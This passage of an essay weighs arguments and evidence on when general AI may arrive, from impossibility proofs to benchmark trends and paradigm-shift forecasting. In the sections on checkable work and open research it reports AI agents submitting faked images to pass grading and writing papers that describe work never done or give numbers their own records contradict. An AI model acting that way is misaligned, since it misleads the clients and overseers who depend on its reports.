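Some people who said general AI would never come thought human creativity couldn't be built into a machine. In ZME Science's *Two Neuroscientists Explain What You Probably Get Wrong About AI*, one of the neuroscientists separates two meanings of creativity. The first is recombining pieces of knowledge in new ways, which the neuroscientist says models can do, often better than people. The second is doing something special that nobody else does, and here the neuroscientist thinks models will fall short. The second meaning is hard to test because it depends partly on what other people are doing and what a culture values. Mathematics provides a fairly clear test case, because the Riemann hypothesis had resisted mathematicians since 1859, so proving it was something nobody else had done. Claude had a human collaborator, but after that result it is harder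 to defend a sharp line between human creativity and machine recombination than it was in 2022.

Interviewees also told Gates that it seemed strange for people to make something smarter than themselves. But a maker doesn't have to be as capable as the thing it makes. Evolution produced intelligent humans without being intelligent itself, and the programmers who built AlphaGo could not have beaten it at Go.

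Some people wanted to discuss consciousness, though Gates tried to steer them away from it. Views on consciousness affect how to interpret the answers, because someone who thinks a system must be conscious to count as AGI can say "never" and still expect machines to do every human job.

### Whether society would stop it

A few interviewees said that people would see the danger as AGI came closer and shut the work down. Unlike all the other reasons, this one assumes that AGI is possible. It is a prediction about politics, which most published timelines, including the AI Futures Project's, leave out.

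Gates doubted that people are good at stopping something with so much money and power behind it. A pause of several years seems much easier to imagine than a permanent one. To prevent AGI forever, a ban would have to hold in every country capable of building it, even as computing power became cheaper. If a worldwide ban had a 5% chance of failing each decade, its chance of lasting 200 years would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So even a fairly robust ban would be more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it.

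### Arguments that machines cannot get there

Interviewees mostly gave informal reasons, but some scholars have tried to show that AGI is impossible, or at least impossible with present methods. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is a complex system, meaning one whose behavior arises from many interacting parts, and that mathematics can't describe such systems well enough to reproduce what they do. They conclude that no computer will reproduce human intelligence, because computers can run only what mathematics can describe.

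*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, another forum post, responds to a version of this argument, which assumes that "we currently lack the mathematics to model complex systems in general". It replies that developers build ever more powerful networks without understanding how they work, and that people built the internet and the global economy without being able to model them accurately. This seems right. A machine also doesn't need to reproduce the brain to do the same work, just as a calculator doesn't imitate a person doing sums. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a trained network is still a mathematical model and will fail when the world stops resembling its training data. That is a serious concern about reliability, but researchers can test for such failures, and it doesn't establish that they are permanent. The premise is also only about the mathematics we have now,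 so it gives little support to the claim that general AI will never come.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but argue that creating a system with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer can keep up. For example, if each extra piece of information doubles the work, a problem with 300 pieces takes about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

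The argument starts by giving an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, very favorable conditions. She can draw as many examples of human behavior as she has time for, each one a situation s paired with what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of those suitable in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is therefore the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin above it. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies suit a situation, guessing works 1% of the time, and a program that succeeded 1.1% of the time could be good enough. Ingenia only needs a reasonable probability of finding such a program. The target is this low because a proof that reaching it is intractable would also apply to any higher target.

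The next step uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already knew to be intractable under standard assumptions. Each example in the puzzle is a string of zeros and ones with a label, also 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the label every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver has to work out which is true.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behavior. She could give it the puzzle's examples, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behavior, and test the resulting program on new examples. Some tens of thousands of these would reveal an edge of one percentage point over a coin flip, and testing them would take little computation. If the program had an edge, a perfect program would have to exist; otherwise, none would. Ingenia's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.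 Since nothing can do that, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that resembles human thought. In the Dutch-language trade magazine Computable, van Rooij calls AGI with human-level cognition "impossible". The magazine's own summary is that there will never be enough computing power to create it through machine learning.

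The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step where Ingenia feeds the puzzle to her method. The proof works only if the method can learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate. But a method for learning human behavior has to work only on human behavior, so its failure on the puzzle's strings would not be a contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same letter for human data and for arbitrary data, which makes the switch easy to miss.

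Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behavior with photographs. The same proof would then establish that no program can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even establish that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof does show that some patterns are too hard for any method to learn, but computer scientists have known that since the 1980s.

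Human behavior is far from arbitrary. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images have regular structure. People's behavior doesn't normally resemble an unlearnable pattern such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backward from the result.

Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that a person can follow any procedure, including one that scrambles information, so human behavior must contain some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and would need pen and paper to do this. Learning might become much easier if the data included their notes. Without them, the task would be impossible but uninteresting, like predicting a coded message without the key.

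This reply is convincing, and the target that van Rooij and colleagues chose makes their position harder to defend. Language models already pick suitable replies far more often than random guessing would. If the theorem covered human conversation, these models would look like counterexamples. Defenders can answer that intractability concerns how the required computation grows as situations become longer without limit, so success at any fixed length doesn't refute the theorem. That is correct, but it also means that the theorem provides no date or limit for situations of the length that people deal with.

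Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is possible. Every learning method has built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, that make some patterns easier to learn than others. Networks designed for images, for instance, suit the structure of natural pictures. Guerzhoy allows that researchers may never find the right biases for general intelligence, but notes that nobody has proved they can't. Children are some evidence that suitable biases exist, since they learn to behave like people from a few years of experience. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce those biases, but nobody has shown that engineers would need nearly as long.

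## Whether present trends lead all the way to general AI

People who expect AGI within a few years and people who expect it much later mostly accept the same measurements. They disagree about whether the measured trends will continue, and about whether AGI would follow if they did. A forecaster can answer yes to one question and no to the other. Someone who thinks computing power will run short in 2032 can still expect AGI in 2029. Another forecaster may expect AI to complete longer and longer software tasks, but doubt that this will ever lead to an AI that can run a company well.

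### What feeds the trends

AI improves because developers spend more money, buy more and better chips, collect more and better data, and find better algorithms. Of these, spending most clearly can't keep growing at its past rate. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the cost of training them had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the largest training run of 2027 cost $1 billion, then at that rate the largest would cost about $80 billion in 2032 and $6.3 trillion in 2037, roughly a fifth of what the US economy produces in a year. A very rich company might pay $80 billion, but nobody could pay $6.3 trillion for one model unless AI had already transformed the economy.

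Chip supply has a similar problem. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, pointed out in July 2026 that part of the early growth came from factories switching existing capacity to AI chips. If AI uses a tenth of the world's advanced chip production, switching the rest multiplies the supply of AI chips by ten, but only once. After that, supply grows only as fast as manufacturers improve their chips and build new factories, which takes years.

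The supply of human writing is also limited, because each year's new books and scientific papers add little to what already exists. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This limit is probably less strict than the limit on spending, because developers can improve their data without finding more of it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster describes a study he funded of public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress in text prediction than better designs did, and that the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it with AI.

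Better algorithms have no comparable limit, though they depend on researchers' ideas and on experiments. If computing power and software contribute equally to progress, and the growth rate of computing power halves, overall progress slows by a quarter. A time horizon that doubled every 135 days would then double every 180, and the wait for AI that can do month-long software tasks, counted from May 2026, would rise from 2.1 years to 2.8. If AI made software progress 1.5 times as fast, it would offset this delay.

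So the limits on inputs are more likely to slow the trends than to stop them, and they matter less for a forecast of AGI in 2028 than for one in the 2030s. If AGI has not arrived when spending levels off, each later year will bring less new computing power than forecasters are used to, and the chance of AGI in any given year should probably fall. That is a good reason for a forecast to have a long tail of late dates even if its most likely date is early.

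### How far the trends have to go

Ord's main objection is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI, so even if progress doesn't slow, a perfect extrapolation of METR's trend wouldn't give a date. Nor does anyone know whether AI has one more layer of ability to master or ten. AI has repeatedly gone from failing a test to scoring almost perfectly, and researchers have then built a harder test for something it still couldn't do.

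A forecaster who trusts the trend but doesn't know whether AGI needs a horizon of a month or a whole career should be unsure about when AGI will arrive by only a few years. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, or 480 times as long as a month of work. The horizon would grow that much in about nine doublings, which take 3.3 years at 135 days each and about five years at 210 days each.

Whether there are further layers is harder to answer, because task length may be the wrong thing to measure. METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks, where longer tasks are harder for AI. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, that relationship does not hold on a set of real freelance projects in design, video, architecture and other fields. If a model can finish a 30-hour data project but fails at a two-hour animation, no single time horizon describes what it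 can do. METR is also having trouble with its own measurements. In the title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Ord illustrates the layers with the history of mathematics. Until the twentieth century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took that over, and from about 1980 software took over most algebra. Each time, mathematicians moved on to the work that was left. If AI now takes over proofs, mathematicians will still have to choose which questions to ask and invent new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

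This history shows that people often mistake one part of a job for the whole of it. But the layers may not go on indefinitely, and AI might master several at once. Ord's objection is therefore a reason to be unsure about the date rather than to expect a late one, and he accepts that very powerful AI could arrive soon.

### Why checkable answers matter so much

The tasks AI has mastered fastest are ones where a computer can check the result. Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts, each graded quickly, cheaply and accurately. For example, a model can try to prove a theorem 100,000 times while a program checks every attempt.

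Running a business provides no such loop. In Ord's example, an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one. If each lost $100,000 over a year, the training would cost $10 billion. The feedback would also be poor, because a café can fail due to roadworks outside, and the year's profit doesn't show which of the manager's thousands of decisions were mistakes.

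Developers could simulate the café, but the model would then learn to please simulated customers. They could also ask another AI to grade the work. The Center for AI Safety tried this on freelance projects and found, according to 新智元, that AI graders scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times as high as human graders did. In one 3D-modeling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape.

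Errors that large would ruin the training signal. Human graders accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, so the AI graders must have accepted around 18%. People would have rejected at least two-thirds of the projects the AI graders accepted. A developer who used those grades as rewards would mostly be training the model to produce work that looks finished.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the idea of AI improving itself seriously. But they object that most evaluations of progress toward self-improving AI use tasks with easily checked answers, so a forecast based on those evaluations extends the faster of the two trends.

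Kapoor and Narayanan also helped run the most direct test of open-ended AI research, published in August as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

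The two agents did all of the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to those of the original authors. They then tested these ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticized a draft, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They could go back and fix a step, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after those first hours.

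Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A larger test gave a similar result in October. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, in directions suggested by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, which is a severe standard. But 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted.

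### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

Mathematics provides the best evidence of what present methods can do when answers can be checked. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models in 2024 could solve hardly any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the fall of 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge followed with a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

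Developers achieved all of this within the present paradigm. The results rule out one way that paradigm might have failed, with networks trained on human writing never getting much beyond what people can do. In a subject where answers can be checked reliably, these networks went from performing like weak students to solving century-old problems in about two years.

Ord replies that proof is only part of mathematics. In an essay that Patel quotes, he finds "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions" or discover profound new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand something, and a proof is often useful mainly for the theory it leads to. An AI company wants whatever improves its next model, even if no one understands why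 it works.

If Patel is right, AI only has to become very good at AI research, and the resulting models will be better at everything else. It doesn't have to close the gap between checkable and open-ended work directly. He accepts that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030, in large part because of the progress in mathematics.

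The argument depends on AI research being checkable enough. Cindy Wu, a critic Patel quotes, objects that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel responds by pointing to measures that already exist, above all how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He adds that methods developed for one narrow task often work more generally. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, to improve translation, and it proved just as good at generating text and images.

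That is a strong point about the past, but a recent test suggests that a good measure isn't enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The gain was easy to measure, so a lack of checkable answers can't explain this result. The agents apparently lacked good enough ideas, or the judgment to pursue them. The test covers a single technique, though, and its results are early. AI's research skills are also uneven inside the companies, according to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

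### Paid work that a computer can't grade

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues test AI on work that lies between a theorem and a research program. They bought 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs, games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

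An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the time. Agents delivered corrupted files, eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, and houses that changed shape from one picture to the next. By July 2026, according to 新智元, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Part of that gain came from a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

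No program can reliably grade these projects, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the objection, which holds that present methods improve only what a computer can check. Either skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, or developers have found usable ways to train on work that is hard to check. Both explanations favor the view that present methods will take AI much further.

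However, the index leaves out much of what Ord and Kapoor's group worry about. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They caution that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at the excluded work. Every project also comes with a brief, so someone has already decided what to make.

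Tasks that are hard to grade therefore pose a different obstacle from tasks with no fixed goal, and AI has made much more progress on the first kind. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work fit this pattern. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which require them to find the relevant background themselves. The leading models scored 65% on average in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models still didn't meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

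| Work | Who sets the goal | Who judges the result | Result in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a stated theorem | The person who poses the problem | A computer | Navier–Stokes problem and Riemann hypothesis solved |
| Freelance projects | The client, in a written brief | Trained evaluators | 41.3% accepted (November) |
| Tasks at a research organization | The employer, with much left to the worker | Staff | 65% average score (October), below employee standard (November) |
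| Open research questions | Largely the researcher | Experts on the question | Neither of 2 papers accepted (August), none of 135 met every condition (October) |

The results get worse from the top of the table to the bottom. But a year earlier, the second row would have looked almost as bad as the last one, so a low score in 2026 is weak evidence of a permanent limit. The agents' failures at open research support Ord's claim that more layers remain, but don't show how long those layers will last.

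### What would settle it

In a November 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo discussed these questions with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median date for full automation is 2040. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they differ mainly on how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, meaning a burst of self-improvement that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. (In the conversation itself, Erdil gives 10–20% over the next three years.)

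Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what happens when the supply of chips and human data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil doubts that better software alone can keep the process going through many successive improvements, and thinks the present evidence is too weak to justify high confidence.

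Waiting until 2029 would only partly settle the disagreement. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 60%, against Erdil's 20%. An explosion before 2029 would then be three times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's, while no explosion would be twice as likely on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's (80% against 40%). If there is no explosion by then, people should trust Kokotajlo's model less, but that wouldn't refute it.

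Erdil's predictions for 2027 can be checked sooner. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models have already gone, within six months, from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Erdil is more cautious than Kokotajlo, so if both predictions fail, that would count against Kokotajlo as well and strengthen the case that something basic is missing. If they succeed, that would fit either of their views.

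How much practice an AI needs to beat the games matters as much as whether it beats them, because present training can already produce a model that wins after a million practice runs. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a game it has never seen, which people do quickly and today's models do not. Sutskever argues that models generalize far worse than people. His argument would be much weaker if new models began to match people's learning speed without a new kind of training, but it would still hold if they won more games and needed as much practice as before.

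Repeating the research tests would distinguish between the views more directly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with newer models and more papers. If AI will automate research in 2027 or 2028, experts should soon start accepting some of the agents' papers, and agents should match the gains from recent human inventions instead of achieving 15% of them. Kapoor and his co-authors have reason to expect scores on checkable tasks to keep rising while most of the agents' papers still fail.

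The Remote Labor Index offers a third test. The odds that the best agent's work would pass rose from 0.19 in July 2026 to 0.70 in November, a factor of 3.7 in four months. If they keep growing at that rate, the automation rate will reach about 72% in March 2027 and 90% in July. If the automation rate stalled near 50% despite better models and larger budgets, that would suggest the remaining projects need an ability that present training doesn't supply. If it reaches 90%, the more informative test will be work the index excludes, such as a months-long project for a client who keeps changing the brief.

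## How long a new paradigm would take to arrive and mature

Whether LLMs can become AGI is a separate question from how long a replacement would take to arrive. People who doubt that LLMs can become AGI often conclude that AGI must be far off, but that follows only if the replacement would be slow to arrive.

### Two routes to AGI

A forecast can treat the two possibilities separately and then add them:

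P(AGI by t) = p · F₁(t) + (1 − p) · F₂(t)

Here p is the chance that present methods are enough for AGI. F₁(t) is the chance that AGI arrives by year t if they are, and F₂(t) is the chance that it arrives by year t if it requires a new paradigm. If LLMs invented their own successor, that would count under F₂, because the system that reached AGI would rest on a different idea.

Ana, the invented forecaster from earlier, thinks present methods may well be enough, but if they aren't, she expects a very long wait. She gave AGI a 35% chance by 2036. She could have reached that figure with p = 40%, F₁ = 80% and F₂ = 5%, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35. If someone persuaded her that a replacement might come quickly, and she raised F₂ to 45%, her total would rise to 59% without any change in her opinion of LLMs.

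### Alexander's argument from past breakthroughs

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimated the wait for a new paradigm in a May 2026 essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs one, and asks how big a change it would have to be. His list of landmarks on the road to today's models has six entries:

- neural networks (1950s)
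- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with extra layers between input and output (1967)
- modern deep learning (2010)
- the transformer and LLMs (2017)
- chatbots trained on human feedback (2022)
- models that reason at length before answering (2024)

Alexander asks which advance on the list is the most recent one that AGI will share with LLMs. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network, and probably deep learning too. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with the transformer. So the missing advance should be about as big as the transformer or, at most, as big as deep learning.

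To turn this into a date, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its exact form, a situation that has lasted a years will last at least t more with probability

a / (a + t)

This equals one half when t = a, so the median wait equals the time already elapsed. The chance that the situation has ended reaches 25% when the formula equals three quarters, at t = a/3.

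| Next advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a shift this big should expect a 25% chance of it happening within three to five years, about as soon as many people who think LLMs can lead to AGI expect AGI to arrive. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks needing a new paradigm means we can stop worrying for decades. But the right-hand side of the table supports the opposite view almost as well, since it gives a 25% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years.

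The next big advance also may not be the one that AGI needs. The transformer was a big advance, but on the view Alexander is answering, it wasn't enough. If only half of the advances of that size would supply what is missing, the chance of a sufficient one within three years falls from 25% to 14%, and the median wait doubles to 18 years.

### When Lindy's law is a reasonable guess

The formula looks arbitrary, but Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives it from simple assumptions. Suppose breakthroughs come at a constant rate of k per year, so the chance of none in t years is e^(−kt). Nobody knows k, so treat every value from zero up to some maximum K as equally likely. The chance of no breakthrough in t years, averaged over all these values, is

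S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

Once Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt). If a years have passed without a breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least t more years is S(a + t) / S(a), or about a / (a + t). Each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the rate was low all along, so the expected wait gets longer even if research doesn't slow down.

Alexander recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance". He illustrates it with a geyser in another essay, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. If you know only that the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the rule gives an 86% chance that it will erupt again within the hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is practically zero. He adds that understanding the process behind a trend is a better way to predict it.

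Even a little knowledge can change the answer a lot. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Caves (2008) argues that people should use the same formula, which he calls Gott's rule, only when nothing about the subject suggests a time scale. One of his examples is the Chicago White Sox, who won baseball's World Series in 1917 and not again until 2005. In 1996, the rule would have given them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming instead that every team has an equal chance each year raises the estimate to 26%, and this requires knowing only roughly how many teams compete.

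Besides the age of AI research, people know how many researchers it has, how much they spend and which ideas they are trying. But nobody has an accepted way to estimate the rate of paradigm shifts from those facts. Lindy's law, which uses only the field's age, is therefore a defensible starting point, though people with specific evidence should be quick to abandon it.

### Which breakthroughs to count

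Alexander's calculation uses one date at a time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give a formula that uses the whole record. If S events have happened since the first one, T years ago (counting that first one), the chance of no further event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

With a single event, this is T / (T + t), which is Lindy's law. The table below applies the formula to Alexander's list, taking 1956 as the date of the first neural networks.

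| Breakthroughs counted | S | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 6 | 3.4 years | 8.6 years |
| The four up to the transformer | 4 | 5.2 years | 13 years |
| Neural networks and deep learning only | 2 | 11 years | 29 years |

Counting all six gives almost exactly Alexander's figures for the transformer. But that count includes training on human feedback and long reasoning, which many critics would call additions to LLMs rather than new paradigms. For a shift as big as deep learning, the waits in the full record are about twice as long as his 5 and 16 years, because the record includes the half-century before 2010.

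The choice of entries matters this much, and Alexander made it while looking back from LLMs. His list contains only ancestors of LLMs, and it leaves out at least one of those, backpropagation. This is the method for working out how to adjust each weight in a many-layered network, and every later entry depends on it. The list has no entry between 1967 and 2010 and three since 2017. Research may have sped up, or recent advances may look bigger because they are recent. A list drawn up in 1985 would probably have included expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which few people now see as a step toward AGI.

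Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their rule gives dates that are too early when the record so far is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Someone who thinks the missing idea is unusually deep would say the warning applies here.

### A growing field and harder ideas

One objection to Alexander is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each new paradigm should take longer than the last. He replies that fields also gain researchers as they age, and that the two effects usually cancel, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. AI has grown unusually fast, and he expects AI systems to join the research, so he thinks the next paradigm will come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. He calls the law a useful upper bound on the wait.

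The most careful attempt to quantify the effect of growth is Davidson's 2021 report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He forecast AGI itself, using only the history of effort put into AI and the fact that it hadn't yet succeeded. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, a close relative of Lindy's law, which gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejected that figure because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, 1956. With a more sensible first-year chance of 1 in 300, the figure for 2036 fell to 4%.

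That 4% chance of AGI by 2036 treats each calendar year as one attempt. To account for the field's growth, Davidson also counted attempts by growth in the total amount of research done, which gave 8%, and by growth in the computing power used, which gave 15%.

Davidson's method also shows that Alexander's cancellation keeps the time between advances constant only while the field grows at a constant rate. Davidson counts each fixed percentage increase in all the research done so far as one attempt, so later attempts take more work. If each new paradigm requires a doubling of that total, and the total grows at 11% a year, the rate at which he assumed the number of researchers would grow until 2036, a new paradigm comes every 6.6 years. At 4% a year, his assumption for later decades, it takes almost 18.

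"Upper bound" is therefore too strong. The spending that has paid for the field's growth can't keep rising as fast through the 2030s, so that growth will slow unless AI itself supplies the extra researchers. Even if the field keeps growing, the search for alternatives may not grow with it. Alexander himself thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If he's right, most of the new researchers are working on the paradigm that, on this view, has to be replaced.

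### From the first paper to a working system

In October 2025, a forum poster who called AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely argued that even if researchers soon found the right paradigm, they would be extremely unlikely to get from its conception to a working AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, who also thinks that LLMs won't become AGI, disagreed.

Byrnes suggested starting from about even odds that a new paradigm would need seven years or less, and he pointed to LLMs as a precedent. In 2018, the approach behind them was little more than a paper or two, and AI couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test. Within seven years, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the approach, and models were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Almost everyone in 2018 would have called an accurate prediction of this progress absurd.

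The post's author answered that the example fails whether or not LLMs lead to AGI. If they do, seven years wasn't enough, and people who expected AGI soon thought it would take another two to seven years, or nine to fourteen from the first proof of concept. If LLMs don't lead to AGI, their history shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that seven years would be enough to reach AGI.

The author also offered slower precedents. Backpropagation dates from 1970, but about four decades passed before researchers used it to train the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. LeCun published his plan for human-level AI in 2022, and two years later he still thought reaching that goal would take at least another decade. Sutton, who also published a research plan in 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030.

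Byrnes accepts that a research program usually takes much longer than seven years if counted from its first obscure paper. But he thinks the count should start later, when the work produces results that impress outsiders. Many small groups have worked on unfashionable ideas for decades, and one of them may already have the right one. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to two years.

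Byrnes has the stronger argument about the phrase "extremely unlikely". The post's author conceded that the claim rested on an intuition from watching the field, and LLMs show that seven years isn't absurdly short. But they don't justify even odds. Byrnes picked an example that grew unusually fast, and no paradigm has yet reached AGI, so past cases can only show how long partial success took. His shorter timeline also doesn't help much with forecasting, because nobody can say when it will start.

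Alexander expects a short delay mainly because the computing power already exists. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says most of that time went into scaling up. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. Byrnes makes a similar point about software tools and engineers who know how to spread one training run across many chips, both of which were much scarcer in 2018.

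The more a new paradigm resembles today's LLMs, the more of the existing chips and software it could use. LeCun's world models are neural networks trained on data, so they could probably use most of them. Byrnes expects something less like an LLM. General tools such as cloud computing would still help, but those built for deep learning might not. He also thinks the brain needs much less computation than today's LLMs. If so, a shortage of chips wouldn't hold such a system back.

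People with new ideas also need enough computing power to test them. By a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly as many as one of the world's largest supercomputers. An AI company can afford that much computing power, but most academics testing an unproven idea can't, and the post's author thinks there is very little money for unfashionable research. This is less of an obstacle for famous researchers such as LeCun and Sutskever, whose companies have raised billions of dollars between them.

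Alexander goes further and suggests that a failure of scaling might barely interrupt progress. He thinks that after a few months of confusion, companies would try the proposals they already have until one worked, and improvement would resume from where it had stopped. In his essay on trends, he describes something similar in aviation, where new kinds of engine kept the airspeed record rising after older ones reached their limits. The record then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next step. AI companies are very willing to pay, but a few months would be enough only if the right proposal already exists in a form that works when scaled up. If it doesn't, companies would first have to wait for someone to discover it.

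### A worked example

A simple model shows how these pieces combine. Assume that sufficiently big shifts come at a known, constant rate of one every nine years. The chance of at least one within t years is then

1 − e^(−t/9)

and the chance of at least two is

1 − e^(−t/9) · (1 + t/9)

If a new paradigm needs five years to mature, it must be discovered within the first five years for AGI to arrive within ten. The last two columns of the table give the total chance of AGI within ten years when F₁ is 90% and F₂ is the constant-rate figure.

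| What AGI needs if present methods fall short | F₂ at ten years | F₂ under Lindy's law | Total if p = 0.2 | Total if p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shift that works at once | 67% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
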